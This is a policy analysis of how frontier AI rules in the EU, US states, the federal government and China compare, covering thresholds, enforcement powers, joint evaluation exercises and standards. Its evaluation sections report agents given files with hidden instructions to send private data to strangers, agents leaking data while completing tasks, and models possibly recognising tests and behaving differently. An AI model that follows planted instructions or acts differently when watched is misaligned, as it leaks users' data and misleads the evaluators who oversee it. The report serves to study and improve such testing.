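McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the American threshold of 10²⁶ to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The threshold is still in use, and South Korea also chose it for the safety duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

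This number may now be too high to catch many frontier models. Crowell & Moring cite analysts who expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. California can therefore require a report on a larger but weaker model and not on a smaller one that is better at hacking.

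The EU is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is lower and creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold that does. The American executive order uses a test of hacking ability instead of compute, so it could cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that the states leave out. A capability test is a better guide to danger, but a developer cannot know the result before training the model, and in this case the public cannot see the threshold either.

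California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, taking other governments' thresholds into account. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation. Until then, a developer can legally treat every model above 10²⁵ operations as covered everywhere, though this means some extra reporting.

### Who can stop a model

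The EU has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. The European Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to RANE (2026), which cites Politico. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, and can fine the provider €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

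The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

US states have very little power to block a model. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. Even for a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, a full year of these penalties would total less than 0.1% of that revenue. Once the developer has filed the statement and paid, the state cannot block a model for doing badly in a test.

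The executive order does not give the federal government such power either. But on 12 June, ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. The restriction included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users.

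The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government did not initially publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders could not check the evidence behind it. The federal government can therefore stop an American developer's model under a power that has no public threshold or test.

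### Is there a real conflict?

None of these rules, as in force in December 2026, forbids something that another requires. The three states make developers publish safety information that the federal government may want to keep secret, but all let them redact it to protect national security. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, and no American law requires the company to keep selling it. China forbids answers that are legal elsewhere, but the EU and the American states don't require a model to give those answers in China, so a company can offer a different version there.

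The federal testing scheme could delay a release in Europe by up to a month. If a developer gives the US government 30 days with a model before any other partner sees it, outside evaluators working under the EU code may have to wait. The developer could still complete both sets of tests.

Classified results are harder to report. A developer might learn from the NSA that its model is better at hacking than its own tests had shown, and American secrecy law could prevent it from telling the AI Office. The developer could run more of its own tests and report those results, but if they still missed the problem, it would knowingly be sending the EU an incomplete report. The safest course would be to withhold the model from Europe until it had fixed the problem, but it would have to do this without explaining why. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

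The export restriction of June 2026 came closest to a conflict. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for evaluation, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. But the Commission's officials are foreign persons under US law, so while the restriction lasted, Anthropic could not have let them test Fable or Mythos without a licence from the US government. The conflict did not arise because the Commission's power to demand access began on 2 August, 33 days after the Commerce Department lifted the restriction.

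## Whether AI evaluators share a common test

The EU and the three American states mostly let developers choose their own tests, so regulators can receive two reports on the same model and be unable to compare them. Nine countries and the EU have been working on this problem since 2024 through a network of public institutes. They have agreed on much of how to run and report a test, but not on which tasks to use or what score should worry a regulator.

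### What two evaluators must have in common

Imagine that institutes in London and Tokyo both test how well the same model can hack. London reports a success rate of 20 per cent and Tokyo reports 89 per cent. Any of these choices could explain some of the gap:

| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers update models, and some hosting companies run a compressed copy that performs worse |
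| Tools | An agent that can run code can try things that a chatbot cannot |
| Elicitation effort | Better prompts or more computation can raise the score |
| Number of attempts | A model that usually fails may still succeed once in ten tries |
| Language | A safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu |
| Grading method | People and automated graders can judge the same answer differently |
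| Pass mark | One country may accept a score that another considers dangerous |

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Evaluators in London have reported the average result across attempts, while evaluators in Tokyo have counted a success if any of ten attempts succeeded. Both methods are valid, but the average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable tool, and Tokyo's measure is more useful to a government worried about attackers who can keep trying.

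Real models are often this inconsistent. In tests that members of the network ran in 2025, one model solved 45 of 79 hacking puzzles on some attempts but failed the same puzzles on others (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

The same exercise shows how much a single setting can change a score. Evaluators gave two openly available models, E and F, the same puzzles while changing one setting at a time. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score by 39 per cent but hardly changed Model F's, perhaps because other settings already limited Model F's randomness. A lighting laboratory could convert halogen readings from one test voltage to another with a single factor, but no single factor would convert these scores, because the effect of temperature depends on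 the model. Evaluators therefore have to agree on the settings in advance, or at least record them so that others can repeat the test.

The choice of puzzles mattered even more. With identical settings, Model E solved about 68 per cent of the puzzles in the Intercode collection and about 11 per cent of those in Cybench, which contains professional-level competition puzzles. If a law requires an evaluation of hacking ability but doesn't name the tasks, developers can choose tasks that give very different scores, even if they all report honestly.

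Other changes made less difference than Seah and colleagues expected. Extra instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect overall. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect either, because the agents did the same work with another tool. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped. But these results come from two models from 2025, and stronger models may make better use of a higher limit.

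### The network and its joint exercises

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from DSIT, the British technology department. The department said the new name reflected the group's priorities. Another likely reason for the name is that governments with very different views on regulating AI can all support better measurement.

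The network's second joint exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the exercise. The evaluators used conversational tasks and a single AI model as the automated grader.

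The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. All the members except the United States took part. The UK led the work on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The body that receives developers' risk reports in Europe therefore also has some experience of testing models itself.

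Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file might contain a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Speakers of each language then graded what the agents had done.

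The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These scores count both unsafe behaviour and failure to do the task. In some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it leaked data, refused to help or could not work the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. A more competent agent could therefore get a better safety score without being any more careful.

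The scores for different languages are not very informative either. The evaluators ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Overall scores were slightly higher in English, but only one of the two models did better in English.

The grading results are more useful. Two other AI models graded the same work as the human graders. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. If an automated grader disagrees with people on 20 per cent of tasks and is more lenient every time, it raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

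Faulty tests also affected some results. The instructions for one hacking puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, which neither model solved, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. When a test measures a dangerous ability, mistakes like these make the model look safer than it is. The evaluators found these mistakes by reading records of the agents' actions, so an institute that looked only at the final scores would have missed them.

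Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later, smaller test that Singapore and South Korea ran together. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute in Singapore and AI Security Institute in the UK.) The test's 12 tasks were more realistic and came from areas such as customer service. Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so a test that checks only task completion would miss the leak.

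### Eight principles and a guide

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to learn before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the question, such as a model's best performance or its ordinary use
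- check their results for faults
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings easy to understand
- take steps to make results robust, including estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

The members could probably agree on these eight points because few evaluators would object to any of them. London and Tokyo could follow all eight and still report 20 and 89 per cent, though readers could then see why the figures differed.

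The members and AI companies also listed five unsettled questions. They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, or on what evaluators should do first when money and time are short. They were also unsure how much to publish, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone.

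In July 2026 the network (NAAIMES) finished a more detailed guide, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It distinguishes between grading answers and producing them. Evaluators who compare models should always grade them in the same way, but they do not always have to give each model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If they want to compare the most that each model can achieve, it is fairer to look for the best prompt for each.

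Searching for better prompts creates a risk that the evaluator will fit them to the particular questions in the test. The guide's answer is to tune prompts on about 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. On a small test this is costly. If a model solves about half the puzzles, the 95 per cent margin of error for n puzzles is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

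The margin of error is 11 percentage points either way for all 79 Intercode puzzles, and 22 points for the 20 or so left after tuning. With only 20, evaluators would struggle to tell a model that solves 40 per cent of such puzzles from one that solves 60 per cent. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more.

Under the guide, evaluators should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the temperature, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. With these details, another institute could repeat most tests of this kind.

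Its biggest limitation is its scope. It does not cover agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether AI helps people more than, say, an internet search would, or how to interpret results. Laws on catastrophic risk, which deal with weapons and loss of control, depend heavily on these harder subjects. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next. It also lists papers by Singapore, Canada and France on three of the five open questions.

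### Technical standards

Standards bodies have produced mostly general guidance and drafts. ISO and IEC, which write international standards, have published a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC (2024)) and an overview of software-testing methods for AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). Both apply to AI in general. Their planned Part 8 is more relevant because it will cover systems that answer written prompts. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* reports that a Singaporean government agency proposed such a standard in April 2026 to make test results easier to compare and repeat. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives September 2025 as the project's start date. ISO says a working group has prepared a draft but still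 lists the project at an early stage.

The European committees have a draft on "quality models", which are lists of the characteristics a good AI system should have. The draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, adapts an ISO/IEC text and is not specific to general-purpose models. It could help European companies use the same vocabulary, but it would not give the AI Office a way to measure a model's ability to hack.

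In the United States, the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards that published an early circular on headlamps. Its most influential draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, gives voluntary advice on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton replied in *NIST benchmark reliability* that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should also measure reliability. NIST has since published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in test scores, which it tried on 22 models. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers organisations a way to build their own assessments. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), takes up one of the subjects that the network's guide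 leaves out. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that American agencies now often use instead of AI.)

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Published January 2024, due for revision |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Reached the publication stage in August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing systems that answer written prompts | In development |
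| prEN ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality models for AI systems | Public enquiry closed March 2026, publication planned for July 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | Draft, January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for test scores | Published February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Building customised assessments | Draft, August 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift from AI | Draft, November 2026, comments until 22 February |

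None of the documents on general-purpose models sets a compulsory test or a pass mark. But NIST's January draft is becoming a shared starting point, because the network based its own guide on the draft and refers to it throughout. An evaluator in Singapore or Canada who follows the guide will use a largely American method.

The American government has mixed motives for this work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre that tests models for the Commerce Department helps to develop voluntary standards, but is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Other countries may be happy to borrow a good American test, but less so if the United States uses its influence over the method to argue against their laws.

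American bodies have started to offer tests as well as advice on testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that grades models on data only NIST holds. Taking part is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few tasks. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

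### Why a common test is hard to maintain

A test can become useless within months. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, it no longer separates them. In the network's second exercise, some groups of conversational tasks already had pass rates of about 99 per cent. Published questions, and possibly their answers, can also end up in the training data for new models. Part 8 of the ISO/IEC standard has been in development for over a year, so any questions fixed at the start might be out of date before it is published. A standard for settings, grading and reporting could last longer, and evaluators could replace the questions as models improve.

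Keeping questions private, as NIST does in its new programme, slows this down. But developers and other governments then have to trust NIST's questions without seeing them.

A good score may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, recommends that designers define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, and justify the claim that the test measures it. This is difficult even for experienced evaluators. In the network's third exercise, a simulated version of the software site GitHub did not accept some of the real site's search commands. Agents often used those commands, so their knowledge of GitHub counted against them.

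Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third exercise, a few agents remarked that they were in a simulation. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report such remarks, but it warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure this. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and two institutes that run the same test can both be misled.

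Secrecy makes it harder for institutes to check each other's work. An institute that publishes its most dangerous test questions, or its best ways around a model's safeguards, could help the people it is worried about. Canada's institute argues for openness in general but would withhold material of this kind. The US government has withheld more. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government finished its framework on 3 August 2026 without publishing the document or the measures it uses. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. Allied governments might see the test in private, but outside evaluators who haven't seen it cannot compare their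 results with it.

### Method or acceptable risk?

Most of the observable disagreement today is about method. Differences in tasks, settings and grading are large enough to explain very different scores for the same model, and none of the network's five open questions is about how much risk is acceptable. But this is weak evidence that governments agree about risk, because the network's guide deliberately doesn't cover how to interpret results.

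The grading disputes show both kinds of disagreement. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, the automated graders classed the request as harmless, a clear mistake that better instructions might prevent. In another case, the human graders had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Better measurement cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how much a society values privacy compared with convenience. The evaluators dealt with such cases by discussing them, which works for 156 tasks among friendly institutes but would be harder if a company's right to sell its model depended on the answer.

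As the methods improve, a larger share of the disagreement will probably be about risk. If London and Tokyo used the same puzzles, settings and graders, they would get similar scores, but they would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. Until governments publish pass marks for dangerous abilities, nobody can measure how much they disagree about acceptable risk.

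## How separate AI rules could be joined

Governments can join their AI rules before they agree on a common test. A state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, Congress can override state laws, and one technical standard or one evaluator's report can count in several places. Companies can also write one set of documents that satisfies several laws. As of December 2026, only this last method saves developers much work.

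### Letting a federal rule count

California, New York and Illinois each have a clause that lets a developer meet some or all of its state duties by following a federal rule. These clauses are a kind of functional equivalence, because the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough.

A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. If a developer declares that it will follow that document, the state treats the developer as complying with the state law for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state law. Since guidance can qualify, a developer could turn voluntary federal advice into a duty that a state attorney general can enforce against it.

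The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the California and New York clauses cover only incident reporting, and the statutes support this reading. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, instead describes the Illinois clause as the same clause with an extra condition about audits. The table draws on Illinois's *Public Act 0538*, New York's *S. 8828* and the copy of California's law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

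| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency's role | May designate a federal rule | May designate a federal rule | Must designate one or more that qualify |
| Duties the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must the federal rule require outside audits? | No | No | Yes, equivalent to Illinois's or stricter |
| Must the state get copies of federal incident reports? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
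| Can a foreign law qualify? | No | No | No |

Read literally, the Illinois clause replaces even the state's protections for employees who report dangers, although the federal rule need not contain such protections. California has a different gap. If a developer there follows a designated federal rule, state officials might never learn of an incident unless federal officials pass the report on.

Illinois has told its agency to designate a federal rule, but none seems to qualify yet. The executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and does not require incident reports or audits.

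These states also do not accept compliance with the EU's AI Act in place of compliance with their own laws, even though the Act requires more evaluation. The Act has no clause that accepts American state laws either. In practice, the extra work is modest, because a developer can reuse most of what it has done and only has to file it again.

One American bill accepts European rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from the law Illinois enacted, would protect developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers the code of practice, or let a federal agency test its models.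 Complying with another state's similar framework would also count. So it's easy enough to write a foreign rule into a state law, but this bill would use the EU's rules to shield companies from lawsuits, and no official would have to find that those rules protect people in Illinois equally well.

### Overriding the state laws

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, as it did for headlamps in 1966. Since late 2025 there have been several attempts to override state AI laws, but none has produced a statute.

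Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers tried in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

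The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can override a state statute only if Congress has given it that power, and no court has tested the FTC's claim to have it.

Federal pressure might still change a state law without overriding it. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The timing alone does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change. Illinois passed its frontier law despite the executive order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after the president's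 warning.

The main proposal in Congress is a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. Obernolte called it a step towards a clear federal framework that promotes innovation and protects Americans from emerging risks (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

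Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state frontier laws. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, set rules for people who deploy or use AI, and choose what AI they buy for their own use.

On 19 November, Trahan called instead for a federal floor that would leave stronger state laws in place. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident. If the federal rule were also a ceiling, it would replace every state deadline. If it were only a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. The floor would protect people in states without a law, but it would not give companies a single rule, because a company operating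 in all three states would still have to report within 72 hours.

A floor also requires someone to decide which state laws are stronger, and Broadband Breakfast asks who that would be. The decision is hard because no single law is strictest on every point. A state might set a shorter deadline than Congress but define an incident more narrowly. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the two laws provision by provision or as a whole.

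The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a ceiling less likely, but President Trump could veto a floor. The state laws will probably stay in force for at least part of 2027.

### Standards that count as compliance

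The EU can turn a technical standard into a route to compliance. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, and a regulator that disagrees has to show why.

A standard of this kind could join rules across borders because any company can follow it, and European bodies can adopt international standards from ISO and IEC. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and New York has a similar requirement. One ISO/IEC standard for testing hacking ability could therefore give a presumption of compliance in Europe and support a developer's framework in the United States,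 without either government having to recognise the other's law.

The standard would carry much more legal weight in Europe than in California, though. In Europe it would help prove compliance, while a developer in California could satisfy the law's wording by explaining that it makes little use of the standard.

Europe has no listed standard that frontier developers can follow to gain a legal presumption of compliance. Its standards bodies have worked mostly on high-risk systems, and international work on testing general-purpose models is still at the draft stage. Until a suitable standard exists, the AI Act lets frontier developers use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but signing the code does not give them that presumption.

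The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. Most of the drafts so far specify how to record a test but leave the choice of tasks to the developer. Following such a standard shows that the developer's records are in order, but not that the test it chose could find the danger.

### One evaluator for several governments

Governments with different laws could still use the same evidence. An outside evaluator would test a model once, and each government would apply its own rules to the results. This would save the time of skilled evaluators, who are scarce, and would avoid a dispute over how much risk is acceptable.

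Two recent arrangements could supply such evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

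METR works inside two leading developers, which makes it the closest thing to a shared evaluator. Suppose it writes a report on a new model in 2028 and three governments want to use that report. The EU's AI Office needs the developer's risk report before the model goes on the market, so if METR's report is delayed, it could come too late for that purpose unless the office gets an early private copy. New York wants a summary of the developer's own risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part. METR's report could support that summary but not replace it. Illinois wants an audit of whether the developer has complied with the law, which a report on what the model can do would not provide.

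Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot send them away, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to publish a damaging report, even if the company cannot veto it.

Before relying on METR's work, a regulator would need a full record of the test settings. It would need the unredacted report, because a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious weakness. It would also need some guarantee that the developer had not narrowed the agreed scope to exclude the most worrying subjects. Someone would have to vouch for METR too, as governments do for the laboratories that test headlamps under the 1958 agreement.

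The AI Act allows a foreign body to check high-risk systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets European requirements. Frontier models have no matching arrangement. Under the code of practice, the developer normally finds the evaluator, and another government's approval of that evaluator has no formal effect.

Regulators' powers to share the information they receive also vary. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, but their laws do not mention foreign regulators. New York's office may send incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include the EU's AI Office. Once its law takes effect in January 2027, New York could probably warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, while California would first have to work out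 whether its law allows this. Amending these clauses would be much easier than agreeing on a common test and would require no extra work from companies.

### One framework for several laws

Companies have made more progress than governments, partly because the state laws followed what leading developers were already doing. New York's legislature wrote in its act that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks.

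Developers also publish a system card with each new model, describing the model and its safety tests. New York accepts a system card as the required report on a new model if it contains the right information, and Crowell & Moring note that Illinois does the same. A developer can therefore meet this duty in both states with one document published on the day of release, as long as the summaries Illinois requires are machine-readable. California's law follows the same template, so the card should work there too.

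The frameworks are harder to combine because companies organise them differently. The versions that three leading developers published in 2025 all covered biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but they treated two other risks differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set formal thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept hacking under review without a formal threshold. Google DeepMind's framework also included harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, but OpenAI's left it out.

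The state definitions of catastrophic risk cover weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, and loss of control. The EU code lists similar risks but adds harmful manipulation. A framework written only for California would therefore be incomplete in Europe, while one that covers the EU's list could serve in all four places.

A single document could also create a legal risk, because the states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a developer's published California framework promises extra tests to satisfy the EU, California can enforce that promise too. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a separate, shorter document for each law. Anthropic did something like this in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California and kept its older policy as voluntary.

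Companies can copy each other's public frameworks, but an agreement between them on when to withhold a model might break competition law. Senators tried to address this with an AI exemption in a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Associated Press reported the same week that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Publicly supporting a policy is very different from agreeing on a common pass mark, but the suit gives companies a reason to be careful.

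Without an agreement, companies may also converge on weak protections, as each lowers its standards to match its rivals'. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### What governments have promised each other

The EU and US *Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management* (2022) sets out plans for shared terms and measurement tools. In April 2024 the two sides announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American institute that later became the Commerce Department's testing centre. These written commitments are only to cooperate, and neither side promised to accept the other's tests.

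The joint statement that the US and EU issued in August 2025 promises to recognise car standards. It also covers American AI chips and digital trade barriers, but not AI evaluation. If the US used tariffs to demand a similar promise on AI evaluation, the EU would have even less evidence to work with than it had for cars, because American crash standards are public while the federal framework for testing AI is partly secret.

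Smith and her co-authors suggest that the midterm elections could bring closer ties between the United States and Europe on AI. Congress can pass laws that make cooperation easier, but the president still runs trade negotiations and the agencies that test models.

Talks between the United States and China have produced bigger headlines and less text.

| Subject | What was said | Form |
|---|---|---|
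| Regular talks on AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | The US announced both after a summit in September 2026 | American announcement |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | President Trump said the two leaders agreed in November that some were needed | Spoken, with no details |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November meeting says the two countries should ensure this | Chinese account |
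| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed on this | Spoken, and in no written statement released after the talks |

Axios reported the September announcement, and Voice of America reported Bessent's remark. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the November meeting. The two governments seem to agree that AI should stay under human control, but they have not published a shared definition of human control or a method for checking it.

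The incident channel is the most practical of these ideas. Two governments can warn each other about an escaped AI agent without sharing a test, recognising a certificate or trusting each other's companies. But they need to agree on what counts as an incident, and the EU and the American states have not done so. Otherwise, Chinese officials might expect a warning about every stolen model while American officials report only thefts that hurt someone.

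### Should governments join their rules now?

Joining rules early could lock in a poor test. If several governments wrote the same AI test into law and models then became too capable for it to distinguish good ones from better ones, all of those governments would still receive reassuring results. They would also have to agree on a replacement.

Different tests can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a test has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three governments use the same test in the same way, they all have that 30 per cent chance of missing it together. If they use three independent tests of equal quality, the chance that all three miss it is much lower:

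0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

That is less than 3 per cent. Real tests are not fully independent, because evaluators borrow each other's methods and a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. The true figure would be in between, but some diversity is still useful.

A common rule may also end up only as strong as the weakest existing one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law would be a poor national standard. The advocacy group objects that the law is hard to update and gives the public little recourse against a company with weak safeguards. It preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

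New York then dropped its release ban to bring its law closer to California's. The ban was the only rule in any of the three states that could have stopped a model for being too dangerous. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the law followed pressure from the technology industry, and that Governor Kathy Hochul praised the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that New York kept several provisions of its own, and the 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's.

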